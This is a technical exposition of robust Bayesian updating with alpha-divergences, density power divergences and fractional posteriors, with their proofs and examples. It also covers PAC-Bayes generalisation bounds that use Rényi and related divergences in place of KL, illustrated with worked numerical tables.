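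The experiments compare forward KL, order 3/4 and a Hellinger update. Some data come from a regression whose noise varies with a predictor, although the model assumes constant noise. The others come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 10, which the model describes correctly. All figures are mean squared errors over 50 simulated datasets.

| Setting and quantity | Forward KL | Order 3/4 | Hellinger |
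|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong noise model, 1 predictor: predicted means | 3.25 | 2.57 | 3.42 |
| Wrong noise model, 20 predictors: predicted means | 25.88 | 14.79 | 17.71 |
| Right model, 50 observations: standard deviation | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.51 |
| Right model, 500 observations: standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Right model, 50 observations, true mean 15 but prior mean 0: mean | 4.43 | 4.29 | 16.88 |

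Order 3/4 gives most of the robustness with little loss of efficiency. The test outcomes contain no noise, so the regression results measure only how well each method recovers the underlying line, not how well it describes the noise.

The Hellinger result in the last row is poor mostly because of the loss's scale. The update uses 1 − affinity, which is a quarter of the order-1/2 power divergence, so the data count for only a quarter as much against the misplaced prior. Under a normal approximation, this effect alone gives an error of about 14. Jewson and colleagues instead attribute the poor result to the bounded loss, which limits how strongly any observation can count against a parameter setting.

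### Doing without a density estimate

The main practical objection is that density estimates become inaccurate in high dimensions. The squared error of a standard kernel estimate of a smooth density falls as n^(−4/(4+d)) in d dimensions, so halving it takes 2.4 times as much data in one dimension and 64 times as much in twenty. The learner must also choose the kernel width, and the posterior depends on whether the data arrive together or in batches, because the density estimate changes with each batch. The regressions above avoid the worst of the dimension problem because they need only the density of a single response given the predictors.

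One reply is to change the divergence. The density power divergence, which Basu, Harris, Hjort and Jones introduced in 1998, has a tuning constant b > 0:

∫ [q^(1+b) − (1 + 1/b) p q^b + (1/b) p^(1+b)]

The last term does not depend on q, so it can be ignored when fitting q. In the middle term p appears only as a factor, so a sample average can replace the integral. The divergence tends to forward KL as b goes to 0, but for other values of b it is not an alpha-divergence. It weights each observation by q^b, the model's density there raised to the power b, instead of by the ratio q/p̂. In the outlier example, b = 0.1 gives a mean of 0.006 without a density estimate.

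Ghosh and Basu (2015), in *Robust Bayes estimation using the density power divergence*, build a posterior from this loss that the learner can update one observation at a time. For the mean of a normal distribution, the efficiency relative to the ordinary posterior mean is 98.8% at b = 0.1 and 94.1% at b = 0.25. In simulated samples of 50 from N(5, 1), with 10% of each sample replaced by the value 8, the mean squared error was 0.108 for the ordinary posterior mean and 0.037 at b = 0.5. On clean data, setting b = 0.5 raised the error from 0.021 to 0.025.

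The drawback of the density-power loss is that the units of measurement matter again. At b = 0.5, switching from metres to centimetres divides the data's weight relative to the prior by ten. Jewson and colleagues ran an experiment with 50 observations, a true mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 10. The density-power posterior at b = 0.5 had a squared error of 93.8 in the mean, compared with 4.43 for forward KL. The model's density was low everywhere, so the loss gave little weight to nearly all the data. High dimensions cause the same problem, and b then needs careful tuning. Purkayastha and Basu propose the weight 1 − e^(−q/β), where β > 0 is a constant. This weight never exceeds 1, but it also depends on the units.

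Another objection to every robust loss is that the outliers may be what the user cares about. In the example, an outcome above 8 has a true probability of 4.9%. The order-1/2 fit gives it less than one in a quadrillion, which would be disastrous for an insurer. But the forward KL fit also gives it only about three in a hundred trillion. Even if the variance is also free, forward KL selects a variance of 5.75 and still gives these outcomes only 0.09%. Changing the loss cannot make a single normal distribution describe two groups. The misfit can be detected, because the order-1/2 divergence stays near 0.10 however much data arrive, and Beran's method includes a goodness-of-fit statistic for this purpose. A learner who then fits a mixture of two normal distributions can recover both groups by ordinary maximum likelihood, because that model contains the target.

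## Why do guarantees for learned densities use orders below one?

Even when we cannot measure a divergence from data, we may be able to prove, before seeing any data, that a learning rule will probably make it small. Many such proofs for learned densities bound a Rényi divergence of order below 1 instead of forward KL. The risk is then the Rényi divergence from the true density to the learned one. The same bounds also include a KL term, which penalizes moving the posterior away from the prior.

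Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang (2016) gave a short proof of this kind in *Bayesian fractional posteriors*. They study the fractional, or tempered, posterior, which raises the likelihood (the probability a candidate gives to the whole dataset) to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior.

### The proof

Let x_1, …, x_n be independent draws from P, and let the model consist of candidates P_θ with densities p_θ, which take the place of Q. The prior π is a distribution over θ. Write R(θ) for the excess log loss of a candidate over the truth on the training data:

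R(θ) = Σ ln( p(x_i) / p_θ(x_i) )

The unknown p cancels when the learner compares two candidates.

The proof starts from the likelihood ratio raised to the power 1 − α, which is e^(−(1−α)R(θ)). For one observation, the expected value of (p_θ/p)^(1−α) under P is ∫ p^α p_θ^(1−α), the affinity. For n independent observations the affinities multiply, so

E[e^(−(1−α)R(θ))] = e^(−(1−α) n D_α(P‖P_θ))

Moving the right-hand side to the left gives a quantity with expected value 1 for every candidate:

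E[e^((1−α)(n D_α(P‖P_θ) − R(θ)))] = 1

The average of this quantity over the prior also has expected value 1, because the learner fixes the prior before seeing the data.

The learner needs a statement about a distribution ρ chosen after seeing the data, and the Donsker–Varadhan inequality provides it. It is the standard change of measure for KL. For any function h of θ and any ρ,

average of h under ρ ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(average of e^h under π)

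This follows because the average of e^h under π equals the average of e^(h − ln(ρ/π)) under ρ, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm. Here the average of the logarithm is the average of h under ρ minus KL(ρ‖π). The two sides are equal when ρ is proportional to π e^h.

Finally, Markov's inequality implies that a nonnegative quantity with expected value 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking h = (1 − α)(n D_α(P‖P_θ) − R(θ)), with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds for every ρ at once:

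average of D_α(P‖P_θ) under ρ ≤ (average of R(θ) under ρ)/n + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / (n(1 − α))

The ρ that minimises the right-hand side is the fractional posterior with power 1 − α, by the equality case of Donsker–Varadhan. A guarantee at order 0.9 on the target therefore applies to a posterior that raises the likelihood to the power 0.1.

Bhattacharya and colleagues put α on the model density, so their α is both the power on the likelihood and the order of the divergence. By skew symmetry, their D_α(P_θ‖P) equals α/(1 − α) · D_{1−α}(P‖P_θ), which gives the bound above. They state the bound for the fractional posterior, and *Concentration of tempered posteriors and of their variational approximations* (Alquier and Ridgway, 2017) extends it to every ρ.

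Older results have the same form. Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, bound the convergence of estimators that minimise total description length by an index of resolvability. This index is the smallest value over densities q of L(q)/n + KL(P‖q), where L(q) is the description length of q. Zhang, in *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, extended this kind of analysis to randomised estimators, including Bayesian posteriors, with KL(ρ‖π) as the complexity.

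### What the factor 1/(1 − α) means

Suppose the model has 1,000 densities, including the true one, with a uniform prior, and the learner has 1,000 observations. If ρ puts all its weight on the true density, then R = 0 and KL(ρ‖π) = ln 1,000 = 6.91. The term ln(1/δ) is 3.00 at 95% confidence, so the bound is 0.0099/(1 − α). The learner does not know which density is true, but the fractional posterior minimises the right-hand side, so it satisfies the same bound.

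| Order on target | Power on likelihood | Bound on D_α | Bound on D_α/α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.110 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.110 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 1.00 |

The last column is the rescaled divergence, whose limits are the two KLs. Its bound grows without limit at both ends.

At order 0 the power is 1 and the rule is ordinary Bayesian updating. The expected likelihood ratio is then ∫ p_θ = 1 for every candidate with the same support as P, so the first step of the proof gives no information about a candidate's distance from the truth. As the order approaches 1, the power approaches 0 and the posterior approaches the prior.

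A better proof could not remove the growth near order 1. Suppose an event has probability 0.001 under P, and one candidate matches P except that it gives the event probability zero and rescales the rest. With probability 0.37, the event does not occur in 1,000 observations. The candidate then has a higher likelihood than P, so with equal prior weights, any posterior that raises the likelihood to a positive power gives the candidate more weight. The candidate's forward KL is infinite, but its Rényi divergence of order α is about 0.001 × α/(1 − α), which is 0.001 at order 1/2, 0.009 at order 0.9 and 0.099 at order 0.99.

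Order 1/2 gives the best guarantee for total variation. Combining the bound with the generalised Pinsker inequality limits V², where V is the sum of |p − q|, to 0.0198/(α(1 − α)). The posterior then misplaces, on average, at most 14% of the probability at order 1/2 and 23% at order 0.9.

### What the fractional posterior gains

To apply the bound, let B be a set of parameters whose densities are close to P in forward KL, and let ρ be the prior restricted to B. Then KL(ρ‖π) equals −ln π(B), and R(θ)/n is typically small on B. The risk therefore falls at a rate that depends only on how much prior probability lies near the truth. Bhattacharya and colleagues assume that KL neighbourhoods of radius ε around the truth have prior probability at least e^(−nε²), and obtain convergence at rate ε in Hellinger distance.

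The standard theory for ordinary posteriors requires this condition and one more. The statistician must construct a sieve, a subset of the model that a limited number of small balls can cover, and show that the prior probability outside it is exponentially small. This rules out many heavy-tailed priors, and counting the balls can be hard for a complicated class of functions.

In general, ordinary posteriors need some condition of this second kind. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite a counterexample in which the prior gives positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of the truth, yet the ordinary posterior concentrates on densities at squared Hellinger distance 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586 from the truth.

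Suppose the truth is uniform on an interval cut into very many small cells. Each bad density equals 2 on half of the cells and 0 on the others. The bad densities here are at the same distance from the truth. With twenty observations in different cells, only about one bad density in a million is positive at all of them, but its likelihood is 2^20, or about a million, times that of the truth. The average likelihood ratio over the bad densities therefore stays near 1 as n grows. If the prior puts very little probability near the truth, the ordinary posterior puts most of its probability on the bad densities. At power 1/2, their average contribution is 2^(−n/2), about 1/1,000 for twenty observations, so the fractional posterior soon gives them little probability. In the published counterexample, the fractional posterior converges at a rate of n^(−1/3), slowed by a factor that depends on the power.

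Bhattacharya and colleagues use this freedom to estimate a convex regression function in d dimensions, which they model as the maximum of a random number of planes. The fractional posterior reaches a root-mean-square error of order n^(−2/(4+d)), the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. The proof does not have to bound the number of balls needed to cover the space of convex functions.

More recent work applies the argument to deep models. *Deep Horseshoe Gaussian Processes* (Castillo and Randrianarisoa, 2024) studies priors that compose several random functions. An earlier analysis of such priors conditioned the random functions on smoothness constraints, which can slow sampling. Fractional posteriors make this conditioning unnecessary, and the posterior adapts to unknown smoothness and ignores irrelevant inputs. *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction*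 (2026) treats priors over the weights of neural networks. For weight densities that decay only polynomially, −ln π(B) grows roughly like k ln(k/ε) for k hidden units and precision ε. The proof assumes nothing about moments, so it allows weights with infinite variance.

### What it costs

A fractional posterior uses less of the data's information. Castillo and Randrianarisoa note that when the likelihood of n observations is raised to a power t below one, nonparametric convergence rates are typically those of an ordinary posterior with nt observations, and the posterior variance of a well-behaved parameter is larger by a factor of 1/t. At power 1/2 the posterior's standard deviation is 1.41 times as large, and at power 0.1 it is 3.16 times as large. The fractional posterior is also not the conditional distribution of the parameter given the data, so its 95% intervals do not have the usual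 Bayesian meaning.

A guarantee at a high order can apply to a posterior that performs worse than the ordinary one. In one easy problem, the data are 1,000 observations from N(0, 1), and the learner estimates the mean with a very flat prior. The order-0.9 divergence averages 0.0050 under the power-0.1 posterior, which the theorem covers, and only 0.0009 under the ordinary posterior, which it does not cover.

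The bounds can also be far above the actual risk. Alquier and Ridgway prove a version for the expected risk, in which KL(P‖P_θ) replaces R(θ)/n and the confidence term disappears. For the same normal problem at order 1/2, with the prior N(0, 100), that bound is 0.0108 at best, while the exact expected risk is 0.00075. Most of the difference comes from the penalty, which grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the prior's width and the posterior's. Such bounds describe well how the risk falls with n, but they estimate its size poorly.

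Some results also hold for ordinary posteriors. Castillo and Randrianarisoa add a prior on the noise variance that depends on n, favours large values and cancels part of the likelihood. The ordinary posterior for the regression function then converges at the same rates, with no sieve. They also cite work on regression with heavy-tailed priors in which ordinary and fractional posteriors converge at the same rate. The counterexample therefore doesn't show that ordinary posteriors usually fail.

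### Wrong models and the learning rate

If no candidate equals P, the expected risk is still bounded by the smallest forward KL from P to any candidate, plus a penalty that shrinks with n. This bound can be weak because its two sides use different divergences. In the earlier outlier example, with 5% of the data around 10 and the rest around 0, the smallest forward KL is 2.18, at mean 0.5, but the order-1/2 Rényi divergence of that fit is only 0.11.

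The fractional posterior is not robust in this example because raising the likelihood to a power does not change which candidate has the highest likelihood. It concentrates around mean 0.5, as the ordinary posterior does. Getting the fit at mean 0 requires changing the loss, as Jewson and colleagues do.

Bhattacharya and colleagues obtain a sharper result by measuring distance from the best candidate θ*, the one with the smallest forward KL from P. They replace p by p_θ* in the likelihood ratio, and the proof works if the expected value of (p_θ/p_θ*)^t under P is at most 1 for every θ. This holds for every power t up to 1 when the model is convex, meaning that any mixture of two candidates is also a candidate. The normal model is not convex. In the outlier example with t = 1/2, the expected value is 5.75 for the candidate with mean 1.5. The condition holds for all candidates only when t is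 below about 0.061, because a few outliers can make a bad candidate look much better than the best one.

Peter Grünwald and co-authors call the power the learning rate and study how to choose it when the model is wrong. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that Grünwald and co-authors found in simulations that the ordinary posterior can fail to converge to the best candidate, and that they recommend a fractional posterior whose power depends on the data. Grünwald's "safe Bayesian" method tries several powers. For each power, it computes the log loss on every observation using the posterior from the earlier observations, and it keeps the power with the lowest total. The method doesn't require knowing P, but it does require computing many posteriors.

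Another response is to enlarge the set of predictions. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) extends the affinity identity from single candidates to averages of m candidate densities, with the m parameters independent under the prior. In the outlier example, an average of twenty normal densities, nineteen with mean 0 and one with mean 10, can match P exactly. However, this adds a penalty for choosing twenty parameters instead of one.

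### Approximate posteriors and dependent data

Because the bound holds for every ρ at once, it covers approximations to the fractional posterior, such as the variational approximations from a simple family that Alquier and Ridgway consider. Replacing the fractional posterior by any ρ raises the right-hand side by exactly KL(ρ‖fractional posterior)/(n(1 − α)). For example, if the fractional posterior of two parameters is normal with correlation 0.9, the best approximation with independent parameters has a KL divergence of 0.83 from it. With 1,000 observations at order 1/2, that adds 0.0017 to the bound.

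The simple family must contain distributions that concentrate near the truth without moving too far from the prior, so a point estimate does not qualify when the prior has a density. Alquier and Ridgway verify the condition for Gaussian approximations in logistic regression and for independent factors in matrix completion, where the approximation converges at the minimax rate.

The proof used the independence of the data only to multiply the affinities. Without independence, the same bound holds for the divergence between the joint distributions of the whole sequence. Banerjee, Rao and Honnappa (2021), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds on Variational Tempered Posteriors for Markov Models*, apply this bound to Markov chains, in which each observation depends on the one before. The hard part is to show that the right-hand side is small, since correlations can inflate the variance of R(θ). They control this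 variance by assuming that the chain's dependence on its past fades quickly enough. Their paper states that the Rényi divergence recovers KL as the order goes to 0, but in their formula this happens as the order goes to 1.

A divergence between whole sequences says little about the next prediction. Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*, instead add up the divergences between the true and predicted distributions at each step, given the past. At every time simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ,

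sum of D_α at each step ≤ excess log loss of the predictions + ln(1/δ)/(1 − α)

The data may be dependent, and the learner may even choose what to observe next. For the class of 1,000 densities, the excess log loss of the Bayesian predictive distributions never exceeds ln 1,000, so at order 1/2 and 95% confidence the sum stays below 12.9 however long the sequence runs.

### When a Rényi guarantee becomes a KL guarantee

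The equivalence of orders between 0 and 1 does not reach forward KL, so a conversion needs another assumption. The usual one is that p/p_θ never exceeds some number V. To compare the divergences, write r for p/p_θ. Forward KL is the average under P_θ of r ln r − r + 1, and the squared Hellinger distance is the average of (√r − 1)². The ratio of these two expressions increases with r, so its value at r = V bounds KL(P‖P_θ)/H:

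KL(P‖P_θ) ≤ c(V) H, where c(V) = (V ln V − V + 1)/(√V − 1)²

The factor c(V) is at most 2 + ln V, and H never exceeds the order-1/2 Rényi divergence. For the class of 1,000 densities, whose bound at order 1/2 is 0.020, the conversion gives:

| Largest density ratio V | c(V) | Bound on average forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.00 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 4.46 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 | 6.30 | 0.125 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.84 | 0.254 |

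The dependence on V is only logarithmic, so even a crude bound on the ratio is useful. If the ratio is unbounded but some Rényi divergence of order above 1 is finite, a similar conversion holds with an extra factor that grows like ln(1/H).

No conversion is possible when a candidate can give zero or far too little probability to events that P produces, as with the omitted event above or a normal fit to a Cauchy target. Data cannot rule this out, since those events may not have occurred yet.

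The learner can sometimes impose the bound on the ratio. For a distribution over 50,000 words, it can mix every candidate with the uniform distribution before training, giving the uniform distribution a weight of 0.001. Every word then has probability at least 2 × 10^(−8), so V is at most 50 million and c(V) is 16.7. The smoothed version of the truth has an excess log loss of at most 0.001 per word, which raises the order-1/2 bound from 0.020 to 0.021. The forward KL bound is then 0.35 nats, whereas without smoothing there might be no such bound.

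Forward KL can also be bounded without a bound on the density ratio if predictions are averaged over the candidates instead of made from a single posterior draw. The ordinary Bayesian mixture over 1,000 densities gives any dataset at least 1/1,000 of the probability that the truth gives it, so its total excess log loss is at most ln 1,000, or about 6.91. The expected excess loss at each step is the expected forward KL from P to the predictive distribution at that step, so the same bound applies to the sum of these KLs. Because KL is convex, averaging the 1,000 successive predictive distributions gives one distribution with expected forward KL of at most about 0.0069. The candidate with the omitted event doesn't break this bound, since the mixture always keeps some weight on the truth. Unlike the Rényi bound, this one holds on average over samples and does not by itself give a 95% guarantee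 of the same size.

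## What changes in PAC-Bayes bounds when Rényi divergence replaces KL?

The guarantees above bound the Rényi divergence between the true density and a learned one. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the divergence is instead the penalty for moving the posterior Q over predictors away from the prior P. Rényi versions of these bounds use orders above 1.

All the papers below use the penalty D_α(Q‖P), which raises the posterior density to the power α and the prior density to the power 1 − α. Order 2 here corresponds to order −1 in the convention of the earlier sections.

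### The KL bound

For a loss between 0 and 1, the standard KL bound, due to Seeger and tightened by Maurer, holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all posteriors at once:

kl(average training loss ‖ average risk) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

Here kl(a‖b) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. It is at least 2(a − b)², which gives the square-root bound in the first section.

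The running example in this section is a learner who has 10,000 observations and wants 95% confidence. The prior over the weights is a normal distribution with unit variances, and the posterior is the same distribution with its mean shifted by a squared distance of 20. The KL penalty is half the squared distance, or 10. Under the square-root form of the bound, the average risk exceeds the average training loss by at most 0.0302. The kl form is tighter when the loss is small. For a training loss of 0.05, it bounds the risk by 0.064, while the square-root form gives 0.080.

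The proof of the KL bound applies the Donsker–Varadhan inequality with h equal to n times the kl gap. This requires the prior average of e^h to be finite, so the loss must have a finite exponential moment, as every bounded loss does.

### A change of measure from Hölder's inequality

Bégin, Germain and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds based on the Rényi Divergence*, replace this step. Let φ be any nonnegative function of the predictor, and let s = α/(α − 1), so that 1/α + 1/s = 1. Rewrite the average of φ under Q as an average under P, then apply Hölder's inequality:

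E_Q[φ] = E_P[(Q/P) φ] ≤ (E_P[(Q/P)^α])^(1/α) × (E_P[φ^s])^(1/s)

Taking logarithms and multiplying by s turns the first factor into the Rényi divergence:

s ln E_Q[φ] ≤ D_α(Q‖P) + ln E_P[φ^s]

On the right-hand side, φ appears only through its s-th moment under the prior. The exponent s is 2 at order 2 and grows without limit as the order falls to 1. Substituting φ = e^(h/s) recovers the Donsker–Varadhan inequality in that limit.

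### The four steps of the proof

Bégin and colleagues organise the proof of both bounds as four inequalities. Let Δ(a, b) be a convex measure of the gap between a training loss a and a risk b, such as kl(a‖b) or 2(a − b)².

1. Jensen's inequality replaces the gap between the two averages by the average gap under Q.
2. The change of measure replaces the average under Q by an average under P plus a penalty.
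3. Markov's inequality replaces the prior average on the observed sample by its expected value over samples, divided by δ.
4. A supremum replaces each predictor's unknown risk by the worst possible one. For classification, the number of training errors is binomial, so the learner can compute this worst case.

The Rényi version gives

Δ(average training loss, average risk) ≤ (e^(D_α(Q‖P)) × B/δ)^(1/s)

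where B is the worst-case expected value of Δ^s. At order 2 with Δ = b − a, B is the largest variance of a binomial proportion, 1/(4n), and the result is a chi-squared bound:

average risk ≤ average training loss + √( (χ²(Q‖P) + 1) / (4nδ) )

In the running example, χ² + 1 is e^20 and this bound allows a gap of 492, so it is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

The bound can be much tighter with Δ = 2(a − b)² and other Rényi orders. For normal distributions with equal variances, the Rényi penalty is the order times the KL penalty. The table gives the resulting allowance, calculated with the normal approximation to the binomial moments.

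| Order | Penalty | Moment of the gap required | Allowed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 10 | exponential | 0.0302 |
| 1.01 | 10.1 | 202nd | 0.046 |
| 1.05 | 10.5 | 42nd | 0.0273 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 22nd | 0.0273 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 12th | 0.038 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 6th | 0.158 |
| 2 | 20 | 4th | 2.07 |

Raising the Rényi order increases the penalty and lowers the moment in the proof. Near order 1 the moment is too large, and at high orders the penalty dominates because it enters through an exponential. The best order here is about 1.08.

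Rényi divergence's small advantage over KL at the best orders comes mostly from the term ln(2√n) rather than from the change of divergence. The term appears because the standard proof multiplies the gap by n, where the exponential moment is barely finite. Multiplying by 0.965n instead removes the dependence on √n and gives a KL allowance of 0.0276.

### How tight each step is

To measure every step, Bégin and colleagues needed a known true distribution, so they treated the 8,124 examples of a mushroom classification dataset as the whole population and drew training sets from it with replacement. The boosting algorithm AdaBoost then learned a weighted vote over a set of simple classifiers, with a uniform prior over them. The three sets they used were 440 one-split rules, 500 decision trees of depth 3, and 500 trees of depth 6.

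The final Rényi bounds were slightly tighter than the KL bounds with the same gap function. With the weak classifiers, the change of measure loosened the bound much less under Rényi than under KL, but Markov's inequality then cancelled most of that gain. With the strongest trees, Markov's inequality loosened the bound only a little, and the supremum step loosened the Rényi bound for the squared gap. Bégin and colleagues report that order 1.1 was close to optimal across their experiments, while the chi-squared bound was much looser.

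The finding about order 1.1 depends on the scale of the problem. With a uniform prior over 500 classifiers, no posterior can have a KL above ln 500 = 6.2. For equal-variance normal distributions, the best order is roughly 1 + 1/KL, so for a KL of 1,000, which is ordinary for a neural network, it is near 1.001. At order 1.1, the allowed gap for that KL would exceed 10^19.

The posterior's variance also matters. If a one-dimensional posterior has twice the prior's variance and the squared distance is still 20, the KL is 10.2, but the Rényi penalty is 12.4 at order 1.1, 30.3 at order 1.5, 191 at order 1.9, and infinite at order 2 and above. In many dimensions, one direction with twice the prior's variance is enough to make the penalty infinite at those orders. Learned posteriors are usually narrower than the prior, which avoids this problem.

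### Heavy-tailed and dependent data

The moment condition matters most when the loss is unbounded. If a regression has noise with a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the squared error has a finite variance but no exponential moment. Alquier and Guedj (2016), in *Simpler PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Hostile Data*, extend the Hölder argument to such cases. For any order above 1, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all posteriors at once,

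|average risk − average training loss| ≤ (M_s × e^(D_α(Q‖P)) / δ)^(1/s)

M_s is the expected s-th power of a predictor's gap, averaged over the prior. The proof uses Hölder's and Markov's inequalities and assumes nothing else about the data, which may be dependent. The remaining statistical problem is to bound M_s.

With independent data and order 2, M_s is v/n, where v is the variance of the loss averaged over the prior, so the allowance is √(v(1 + χ²)/(nδ)). Linear regression with squared error then needs only finite fourth moments of the inputs, the outcomes and the prior. For time series, Alquier and Guedj measure dependence by mixing coefficients, which compare the probability that a present and a later event both occur with the product of their separate probabilities. If the coefficients have a finite sum, a bounded loss gives an M_2 of order 1/n, as with independent data. An autoregression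 with unbounded outcomes requires a finite sixth moment and a faster decay of the coefficients. Alquier and Guedj believed their bound was the first PAC-Bayes bound for time series that assumed neither boundedness nor exponential moments. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also uses Rényi divergence because the rewards have no exponential moment.

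Replacing KL with the order-2 Rényi divergence makes the bound more sensitive to the confidence level. Moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence multiplies the order-2 allowance by 7.1, because the allowance scales as 1/√δ. In the running example, the same change multiplies the KL allowance by 1.10.

The size of the class also affects the allowance. For the best of 1,000 predictors with a loss between 0 and 1, the order-2 allowance at 10,000 observations is 0.71. When the loss has Gaussian-like tails, Alquier and Guedj can set s in advance to 2 ln(2K/δ) for K predictors. Here s is 21.2, which corresponds to an order of 1.05, and the allowance falls to 0.038. The union bound from the first section gives 0.022.

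In a model with d effective dimensions, the order-2 allowance shrinks only as n^(−1/(d+2)), so with ten dimensions, halving it takes 4,096 times as much data. Alquier and Guedj give an exponent twice as large because they drop a square root in their optimisation. At d = 1, their printed rate would be faster than 1/√n, which they show cannot be beaten.

The posterior that minimises the bound also changes shape. Under KL, a predictor's weight falls exponentially with its training loss. Under Rényi divergence of order α, the weight is proportional to (c − training loss)^(1/(α−1)) for some cutoff c, and predictors with a loss above c get zero weight. At order 2 the weight falls linearly with the loss, and at order 1.1 it is proportional to (c − training loss)^10.

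For nonnegative losses, however, KL asks for less than the usual statement suggests. A bound on the risk from above fails only if the training loss falls far below the risk, and a nonnegative loss cannot be far below its mean. Since e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0, any nonnegative loss with second moment m satisfies

E[e^(λ(risk − loss))] ≤ e^(λ²m/2)

for every λ > 0. With independent data, the Donsker–Varadhan argument then gives

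average risk ≤ average training loss + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(λn) + λm/2

if m bounds the second moment for every predictor. In the running example with m = 1 and λ = 0.05, fixed beforehand, the allowance is 0.051. The order-2 allowance with a variance of 1 is 985. The Rényi bound is still useful when the loss can be very negative, when a lower bound on the risk is also needed, or when the data are dependent and only their covariances are under control.

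### A guarantee for one sampled predictor

The bounds so far concern the average risk of predictors drawn from Q. This suits a system that draws a new predictor for each input, but most systems use one fixed predictor. *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical diagnosis, which should not change at random when the same patient asks twice.

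A single-draw bound holds with probability 1 − δ over both the data and one draw h from the posterior. Rivasplata and co-authors proved a general version, which Bastian and colleagues restate. Take any function φ of the predictor and the data. Under the posterior, the average of (P(h)/Q(h))e^φ is at most the average of e^φ under the prior. Markov's inequality then gives

φ(h, data) ≤ ln(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(E[e^φ]/δ)

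where the expectation is over fresh data and a draw from the prior. The penalty is the logarithm of the density ratio at the sampled predictor, and its average over draws is KL(Q‖P).

Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) use Rényi divergence instead. They apply Markov's inequality once to the draw of h and once to the data, each with half the allowed failure probability, and use Hölder's inequality to pass from posterior to prior:

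s ln φ(h, data) ≤ D_α(Q‖P) + ((2α − 1)/(α − 1)) ln(2/δ) + ln E[φ^s]

Rényi divergence suits bounds for a single draw because the Hölder step bounds the average of φ, which Markov's inequality can turn into a bound on φ for that draw. Donsker–Varadhan bounds only the average of ln φ. Viallard and colleagues choose φ so that φ^s = e^(n kl), so the bound still uses an exponential moment and δ enters through a logarithm even at order 2.

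In the running example, the order-2 Rényi bound limits n times the kl gap to 20 + ln(16√n/δ³) = 36.4, which allows a gap of 0.043. The density-ratio bound limits it to 18.3 for a typical draw, which allows 0.030. The log density ratio has mean 10 and standard deviation 4.5 across draws, and it is below 20 in 98.7% of them. The Rényi bound is therefore nearly always looser, as Viallard and colleagues expect from theory.

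Viallard and colleagues prefer the Rényi penalty because it is easier to minimise. During training, the gradient of the log density ratio contains the random noise that produced the sampled weights. In units of the posterior's standard deviation, the useful part of the gradient has length √20 ≈ 4.5 in this example, while for a million weights the noise has length about 1,000. The Rényi penalty between two normal distributions is the squared distance between their centres, divided by the variance, and its gradient has no noise. In their experiments with neural networks, minimising this penalty was more stable and gave better results. They first learned a prior on a separate part of the data, choosing among the networks saved after each pass, and then refined it on the rest.

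These bounds cover only the posterior that one fixed algorithm outputs, not every posterior at once. They are also limited by their Rényi penalty. *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) points out that this penalty depends on the whole class of predictors, while the density ratio depends only on the sampled one. Bastian and colleagues build on both theorems, drawing one set of weights for a majority vote and keeping it. They report faster training than for votes redrawn at each prediction, with competitive accuracy and guarantees.

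### Penalties smaller than KL

Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases, so every order above 1 gives a penalty at least as large as KL. A Rényi bound of such an order can be tighter only if another step of the proof is tighter, and it is infinite whenever KL is. Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026), in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, give the example of a learner that reports the mean of its data, for which KL is infinite whatever the prior. They condition on one block of the data at a time. Given only that block, the reported mean is still random and the KL is finite. The resulting bound holds on average over datasets, and they prove that a high-probability version cannot in general have both the same rate and a logarithmic dependence on δ.

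Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds*, look for a divergence that is smaller than KL. Theirs is neither a Rényi divergence nor a power divergence. They call it the ZCP divergence, after Zhang, Cutkosky and Paschalidis, whose work on online learning suggested it. With r = Q/P, it is

ZCP(Q, P; c) = E_P[ |r − 1| √ln(1 + c²(r − 1)²) ]

For large ratios, the quantity inside the average grows like r√(ln r), compared with r ln r for KL. Up to constants and a logarithm of c, ZCP is at most √(KL × TV) + TV, where TV is the total variation distance between posterior and prior. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, for all posteriors and all sample sizes at once,

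average gap ≤ (√2 ZCP(Q, P; √(2n)/δ) + 2 + √ln(2√n/δ)) / √n

Because TV never exceeds 1, the new bound is never worse than the KL bound, up to constants and logarithms. For some posteriors it is better by an arbitrarily large factor. These posteriors keep most of the prior unchanged and move a little probability very far. In one of the paper's examples, the posterior keeps a fraction 1 − w of a normal prior and spreads the remaining w over a normal distribution 1/w times as wide. The KL is then about 1/(2w), but KL × TV is at most 1/2.

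The constants matter at realistic sample sizes. These are the allowed gaps at 10,000 observations and 95% confidence:

| Posterior | KL | KL bound | ZCP bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 10 | 0.030 | 0.19 |
| Spread posterior, w = 1/100 | about 50 | 0.054 | 0.062 |
| Spread posterior, w = 1/1,000 | about 500 | 0.159 | 0.061 |

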